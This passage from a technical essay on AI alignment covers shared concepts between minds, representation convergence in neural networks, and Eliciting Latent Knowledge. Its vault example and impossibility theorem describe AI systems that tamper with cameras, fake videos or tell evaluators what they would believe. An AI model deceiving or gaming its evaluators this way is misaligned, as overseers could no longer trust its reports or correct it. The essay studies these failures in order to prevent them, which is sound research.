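However, a system that only stores raw data can meet the theorem's conditions, since Bob may use X₁ as his latent. Such a system has the information but may lack the concept, like a coffee robot that sees the laptop only as pixels. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

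#### The assumptions

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two observables, although they may disagree about everything else. This is reasonable for the colour of a bicycle in two parts of a photograph, but less so when people consult a system because it predicts better than they do. A family that expects ghosts to move the furniture and a system that doesn't will also make different predictions about the furniture. The approximate version of the theorem relaxes the mediation and redundancy conditions but still requires identical predictions.

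The agents must also divide the world into the same two observables, because a latent can be natural under one division and not under another. Temperature is a natural latent when X₁ and X₂ are large regions of gas that are far apart. If they are tiny neighbouring specks, each contains too few molecules to reveal the temperature precisely, and collisions between them create connections that the temperature doesn't explain. In a similar example from Wentworth and Lorell, treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as 1,000 separate observables gives a poor error bound, while grouping them into two batches of 500 gives a much better one.

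Finally, the system's latents must explain all the dependence between the observables. If a medical system treats sleep and appetite as unrelated, or explains only part of the connection, the theorem doesn't apply.

Even when all these assumptions hold, there may be no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. The doctors' patients can have any combination of the two symptoms, so the only functions that always agree are constants. A constant is redundant, but it can't explain why the symptoms usually occur together.

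The concepts people value need not be natural latents. For example, a mug's shape and colour may not reveal whether its owner considers it too precious to use. How the owner handles the mug and how the owner talks about it might both reveal this, so it could be a natural latent over those two observables if the system has access to both. A friend's face and voice usually both show whether the friend is happy. But when an unhappy friend smiles convincingly, the face no longer shows this, and this is a case where someone who cares about the friend most needs to be able to tell.

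### Condensation

People use many concepts together, some broad and some narrow. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published condensation, a theory about whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* explains it with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The arrangement that minimizes the total amount of text fetched puts information shared by several answers in one notebook. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics could share a notebook on differential equations.

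Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then picked from two in that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic carries 1 bit of information, and so does each choice of word. The table compares how many bits are needed to answer questions about some of the words under three arrangements. The minimum is the amount of information in the answer.

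| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Share the topic among all three | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Share the topic between words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement reaches the lowest cost for every question. Eisenstat proved that if two systems of concepts both come close to the lowest cost, they must approximately correspond. This means each concept in one system is nearly determined by the concepts in the other that apply to at least the same observables.

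This result differs from Wentworth and Lorell's in two main ways. A natural latent is a single variable that every observable reveals, whereas condensation also covers concepts shared by only some observables and details that belong to just one. Condensation also requires both systems to be well organised, while Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use any latent that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. This requirement excludes a system that merely stores the first word and uses it to predict the others, because it would have to look up the first word to answer a question about the second.

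Demski points out in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that both theories start from a few variables the agents already share, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and use these to derive agreement about more abstract concepts.

Some data can't be condensed well. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, and a lamp turns on if the results differ. Any two of these three facts are independent, so no two share information. If each fact has its own notebook, answering a question about all three means reading 3 bits, although the answer contains only 2 because any two facts determine the third. A shared notebook would reduce this number only by increasing the number of bits read for some other question. Demski also notes in *Condensation* that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule about fetching every tagged notebook seems artificial.

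In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat examines cases where concepts don't match one to one. Suppose two people summarise a hiker's random wandering by recording the hiker's position at different times. No record in one summary exactly matches a record in the other, but a few records from one are enough to estimate each record in the other fairly well. A user's single concept might likewise correspond to a combination of several of the system's concepts, so a search for one matching variable would miss it. Eisenstat also asks for less artificial examples of data that satisfy the stronger versions of the theory, since the main example so far consists of dice rolls.

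Kirchner applied the cost measure to features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder's features came 86% of the way to the best possible score. But when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, a simpler statistical method did better, because the autoencoder split that concept into separate features for individual words. Kirchner did not test the theory's central claim that two well-scoring systems agree with each other.

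### Do separately trained networks converge?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis goes beyond the theorem by holding that many kinds of mind in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this of natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain the connection between the observables, which suits a system with limited capacity. It also contains all the information that every observable reveals, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input.

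In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis: as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test it, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions, then check whether the two models represent the same items as similar.

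*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two flaws in the usual ways of comparing neural networks. Some similarity scores rise when networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

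To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the best score many times. This gives a threshold c that chance alone rarely exceeds. They then rescaled the real score T:

T_calibrated = max((T − c) / (1 − c), 0)

With a threshold of 0.4, the correction lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.17. After correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. It remained for measures of whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in different networks, though the distances to those neighbours did not match.

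*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison mixed two questions. The measures of the whole arrangement depended on exact numerical relations, while the measures of neighbours depended only on which items were close. The paper therefore used a measure that connects all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links two networks share. This measure covers the whole arrangement but ignores the lengths of the links. It also showed convergence, so the agreement isn't limited to close neighbours.

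When You and colleagues also required the networks to agree on distances, the convergence weakened. They weighted each shared link by:

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks, each relative to that network's overall scale, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 20%, the link keeps 83% of its weight at τ = 1 but almost none at τ = 0.01, where even a 1% difference removes nearly two-thirds of the weight. The stricter tests therefore show that exact distances differ between networks, but they can't rule out that the distances roughly match. Even small mismatches are a problem for Goldstone and Rogosky's algorithm, which depends on distances and tolerates only small differences. A method that used only the order of distances might suit neural networks better.

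*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. Networks may also converge in only part of their processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.875 between language models' representations before the models make a decision, but only 0.274 afterwards. Gröger and colleagues found this measure to be inflated, so the contrast is more informative than either number. Two systems might therefore describe a situation similarly but use the description differently.

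Even if two networks arrange their representations similarly, that also doesn't establish what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a unit in a network responds to both wolves and snow, it might represent wolves and respond to snow by mistake, or it might represent "wolf or snow". A second network with the same pattern of responses would match the first under either interpretation, so comparing the two can't show which interpretation is correct.

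#### Shared data and shared scale

Networks may converge because they learn from the same human sources, rather than because the world has one natural set of divisions. People choose what to photograph and write the captions, and most cameras record the light that human eyes can see. A vision model and a language model may both place cars near lorries because people photograph and describe them in similar settings. Adding satellite images or medical scans would broaden the data, but people chose those instruments and what to record with them. Nearly all this material also concerns objects of roughly human size, whereas a system trained only on simulations of molecules might have no use for the concept of a chair.

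AlphaZero provides a better test, because it learned chess without human games. It still arrived at many human concepts, which suggests that shared data isn't the only cause of convergence. It also developed some concepts of its own. Chess is an unusually favourable case, because people and AlphaZero have the same board, rules and aim. Outside games, a person and a system may differ even in which observables they treat as important.

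If convergence depends mainly on human data, it can still help people who use current systems, since they want those systems to have human concepts. But it might not continue in systems that learn mostly from their own experience or from scientific measurements.

How well concepts can be translated also depends on what kind they are. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a system that has learned to recognise everyday things such as dogs and tables is unlikely to replace those concepts as it becomes more capable, because there may be no better way to predict what people count as a dog. Theoretical concepts are less stable. People have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of physics but not their concept of a dog, and an advanced system might replace our concepts of physics too.

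People invent some concepts, such as the pawn in chess, for a purpose. Nobody would group pieces of wood as pawns without the game. Many everyday goals depend on similar inventions, such as rent, deadlines and consent. A system can learn these concepts from people who use them, but it has little reason to arrive at them by studying the physical world alone.

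## Can feedback work when the evaluator cannot grasp what the system knows?

A person and a system can mean the same thing by "the diamond is in the room" even when only the system can tell whether it is true. The person's feedback then rewards whatever looks convincing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, often shortened to ELK. The task is to train a system to report facts it has worked out but people can't observe.

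### The guarded diamond

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that no person can operate it, so an AI system does. The system's predictor uses a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

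Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others that replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera get the same rating. Extra cameras would make such deception harder, but a system that can carry out very complex plans might get around them all. Christiano and colleagues also dislike the idea of adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor instead. To predict the video after a hidden theft, the predictor must somehow take the theft into account. The proposal adds a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

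### Two reporters that fit the same answers

For their analysis, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each position in the building, while one of the person's variables is the diamond's location. A reporter called the direct translator works out the person's variables from the predictor's, here by checking which position contains the diamond. Another reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video.

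| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves an obvious photograph | A crooked photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | The diamond | No | Yes |

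People can label the first three situations reliably, and both reporters get them right, so the training data don't favour either one. Labelling errors would favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and make ten predictable errors, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 990.

#### Why concept mismatch favours the simulator

When both reporters fit the data, the one that training produces depends on which is easier to learn. One proposed remedy is to penalise complexity during training. The human simulator needs the person's whole model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, whereas the direct translator needs only a rule for each of the person's concepts. If the predictor has a variable for the location of the diamond, the translator can copy it, and training with the penalty should produce the translator.

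The counterexample to penalizing size is a predictor whose concepts are far from the person's. The human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the person's model, but the translator has to grow because it must build "diamond" out of whatever the predictor uses. If the human simulator takes a million numbers to describe, a translator might take 10,000 for a predictor that represents solid objects but ten million for one that represents atoms or fields. In the second case, the penalty would select the human simulator. Training a separate reporter for a single question doesn't avoid this, since the rule for one concept can be longer than the whole human model.

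Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real system to think purely in terms of physics. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of a network's calculations correspond to nothing a person would recognise as a concept. A system trained on human text probably already represents something close to our concept of a diamond, so the counterexample is less worrying there than for a system that learns mainly from sensor readings, or for questions about things people rarely describe.

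#### Labels from the person who did the tampering

Another remedy is to improve the data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

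But the operator planned the trick using human concepts. A reporter that imitated an unusually thorough person checking all 100 flaws would match the operator's labels, but it would still miss an attack that relied on a property of transistors that nobody understands.

Christiano and colleagues also considered having people adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the videos. Those people could then, in principle, understand any attack that the system could. In the worst case, however, the best model has no variable for diamonds or thieves, so people using it could not label the videos.

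Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so a rejected method might still work for most real systems. Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that some method would work even in the worst case.

### Experiments with deliberately flawed feedback

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model how its feedback is flawed. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator, and when the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model learns how its behaviour should change with the description and extends that pattern to the better evaluator.

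They tested this on two small open models. The first was Llama-3.1-8B. Another model wrote its training data, which consisted of political answers from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the description named the viewpoint. After training on these biased answers, Llama received the label "UNBIASED" and 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each asking about one topic from two opposing sides. An automated judge decided whether it had treated both sides equally.

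The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, but accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. If these values were evenly spread, a model that didn't know the evaluator's suggestibility would earn as much on average by accepting wrong answers as by rejecting them. The description gave the suggestibility level, and the test used 0%, which never occurred in training.

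| Training | Even-handed political answers | False-positive rate, addition | Accuracy, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Flawed feedback, no description | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Flawed feedback, shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Flawed feedback, correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Shuffled descriptions didn't help, so the benefit came from what the descriptions said and not from the extra text. In the political test, the unshuffled descriptions undid slightly less than half of the damage caused by the biased answers. Harris and colleagues treat that result as only a rough indication, because the judge and the model that wrote the training answers came from the same family. In the addition test, the model learned to follow the description in six of the nine training runs and kept accepting wrong answers in the other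 three.

Neither experiment involved knowledge that a real evaluator lacks. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, and the researchers could describe the flaws in the feedback because they had put them there. The owner of the vault could tell the system that the camera has a blind spot, but couldn't describe a kind of tampering that nobody has thought of. The system might also take "an ideal evaluator" to mean the most thorough person imaginable, and it would then behave like the reporter that defeated the operator's labels.

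Probes are another approach, but those that Prasad and colleagues used against hallucinations learned from a model that could look claims up on the web. ELK concerns questions for which no such check exists. In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) report an average accuracy of 84.7% at recovering knowledge that three open models had but didn't express. As they describe it, though, the method takes the correct answer as an input, then finds and strengthens the activations that make this answer more likely. Evaluators therefore can't use it to learn anything they don't already know. The reported average is also unreliable, because the paper's results table gives 83.4%.

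### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) states the informal argument mathematically. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each node is a chance event, a decision or a utility (the reward). In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, and the system's decision depends on the measurements and the question. The developers don't observe the sunshine either, so the diagram can't contain an arrow from sunshine to the reward.

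The paper distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. In symbols, the answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ:

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

P_A is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. If a football referee follows linesmen who are right 99% of the time, the referee is always honest but occasionally wrong. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it finds the best behaviour under every change to its environment. They prove that a system that is sufficiently capable and observes enough to determine the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. If developers could always reward such a system's true answers, they would also be rewarding its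 honest ones.

The two main theorems concern evaluators who can't always do this:

- If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest, because it earns the most reward by repeating the mistakes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an "evaluation simulator", a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training.

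The proof of the second theorem compares two goals. One gives a reward of 1 for the answer that is most probably true, and the other for agreeing with the evaluator. If the evaluator is right throughout training, the same behaviour is best for both goals, so a system that always pursues agreement does perfectly there. For example, an engineer may label every training program correctly but overlook a subtle bug in a later one. An honest system would report the bug, while the evaluation simulator would call the program correct. Both do equally well on the training programs, so an indifferent training method has no basis for choosing between them.

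The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the result. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. A penalty on complexity violates that assumption, as does a method that examines the system's activations. Even ordinary training tends to find some solutions more easily than others. The theorem doesn't show that any of these preferences would fail, but it does explain why better behaviour in training can't guarantee honesty without them. The theorem about predictable mistakes also has technical conditions, including that the system's answers affect only its reward.

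Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system share the same set of variables, and that every question refers to exactly one of them, so the result doesn't yet address concept mismatch. If the system has no variable for the diamond, the definition of honesty doesn't apply, because the system assigns no probability to where the diamond is. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean in such a case. One would first have to specify a translation and then define honesty relative to it. The theorem does show that the choice between honesty and simulation arises even when all the concepts match, so removing the mismatch wouldn't solve ELK by itself.

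### Inferring the goal through the evaluator's beliefs

Another approach is to allow for evaluators' mistakes when interpreting their feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. An ordinary learner would infer from this approval that the evaluators like hands in front of balls, but a learner that accounts for their belief that the hand was grasping the ball can infer that they like grasping.

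A human belief model, as Lang and Forré define it, has four parts:

- a set of features that the person cares about
- the "ontology" λ, which gives the true strength of each feature in a course of behaviour ξ (a narrower use of the word than de Blanc's)
- the feature belief function ε, which gives the strength of each feature that the person believes in after an observation o
- the set V of reward weights that the developers consider possible.

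If the person's weights are R, the true value of the behaviour and the feedback on the observation are:

G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R  and  F(o) = ε(o) · R

The learner has the belief model and the feedback F. It looks for weights that reproduce the feedback and uses them to calculate G. Several sets of weights may fit, but the person's values can still be recovered if all allowed weights that give the same feedback for every observation also give the same value to every possible behaviour. Lang and Forré call a belief model with this property complete. A model is complete if every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o). When V contains all possible weights, this condition is also necessary.

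An evaluator with inaccurate beliefs can still meet the condition. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code and notices none in any other piece. Weights that reward security flaws then fit the feedback as well as the true weights do. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a flaw makes the true weights recoverable, even though the evaluator still misjudges the original piece.

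#### Translating between two sets of features

In practice, nobody has a list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore let the learner use the system's own features, with a true strength λ̂(ξ) for each behaviour and a version ε̂(o) of what the person believes, expressed in those features. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the system's features into the person's:

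Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every behaviour ξ

It is belief-compatible if it also translates the beliefs correctly:

Ψε̂(o) = ε(o) for every observation o

If such a matrix Ψ exists, the system's features can express all the values and feedback that the person's features can. If the system's belief model is also complete, any allowed weights that reproduce the feedback give every behaviour its true value. The learner doesn't need to know Ψ.

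#### A small case

Suppose the owner of the vault cares about two features, whether the diamond is in the building and whether there is damage. The system has three features: diamond on the pedestal, diamond in a floor safe, and damage. The translation adds the first two of these numbers and copies the third:

Ψ = [1 1 0; 0 0 1]

The owner gives 10 points if the diamond is in the building and deducts 4 for damage. The table shows the feedback on four videos.

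| What happens | Actual system features | Owner's belief, in system features | Owner's belief, in the owner's features | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| The diamond moves to the floor safe | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| A thief breaks a wall but leaves the diamond | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | 6 |
| A thief breaks a wall, takes the diamond and fakes the video | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |

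Let the system's weights be w₁, w₂ and w₃. A learner that interprets the feedback using the owner's beliefs gets w₁ = 10, w₂ = 10 and w₁ + w₃ = 6, so w₃ = −4. It correctly values the hidden theft at −4, although the owner rated it 10. A learner that applies the feedback to the actual features gets w₁ = 10, w₁ + w₃ = 6 and w₃ = 10, which can't all be true. The least-squares fit is w₁ = w₃ ≈ 5.3, which wrongly implies that the owner likes damage.

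Without the video with the floor safe, the other videos still determine both weights in the owner's features, but w₂ could be anything. A system that draws finer distinctions than the person may therefore need more varied feedback. If the developers knew that the owner doesn't care where in the building the diamond is, they could avoid this need by allowing only weights with w₁ = w₂. Lang and Forré show a similar benefit in a small grid world, where the learner can recover the person's values once it assumes that rotating or reflecting the scene makes no difference to those values.

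The opposite case, where the system lacks a concept the evaluator has, is worse. If the system had no feature for the floor safe, it would represent both a diamond in the safe and a stolen diamond as (0, 0). No translation could tell them apart, and more feedback wouldn't help, just as it doesn't help the robot whose features leave out the laptop.

#### Building a belief model in practice

Lang and Forré suggest using the activations of a highly capable AI model as λ̂. They cite evidence, including work with sparse autoencoders, that such models represent many human concepts linearly. An exact translation also requires the model to be able to compute every feature the person cares about, even a hard one such as whether a proof is correct.

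The function ε̂ is harder to obtain, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest three ways to get it:

- Use the same model but show it only what the person saw. This works if the missing facts can't be worked out from the observation, however capable the model is.
- Add a prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator:", or fine-tune the model to do this.
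- Use an earlier, less capable version of the model, in the hope that it overlooks the same things as a person.

Developers would then train a linear reward on the activations from ε̂ to predict the person's feedback, and apply the same weights to the activations from λ̂. In ELK terms, the learner simulates the person to explain the feedback, but scores the system's behaviour by what actually happened.

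If a model has 4,096 activations that can vary in every direction, and the developers can't rule out any weights in advance, the observations would also have to produce at least 4,096 linearly independent beliefs. For every harmful feature that could occur, the person would have to sometimes believe it is present. The theory also assumes that the person can score each observation exactly and that values are a weighted sum of features. Lang and Forré report no experiments with the proposal.

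The prompt is a particular weak point because a model can answer as a person would while its activations still contain facts the person missed. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could read the truth from a model's activations even though its output was false. In the vault, the model might say the diamond is safe while its activations still represent the theft. The learner would then attribute the owner's 10 points to a broken wall and a missing diamond, as it would without a belief model. Developers could check for this by staging thefts and testing whether a probe trained to detect thefts still finds them in the activations meant to represent the owner's beliefs.
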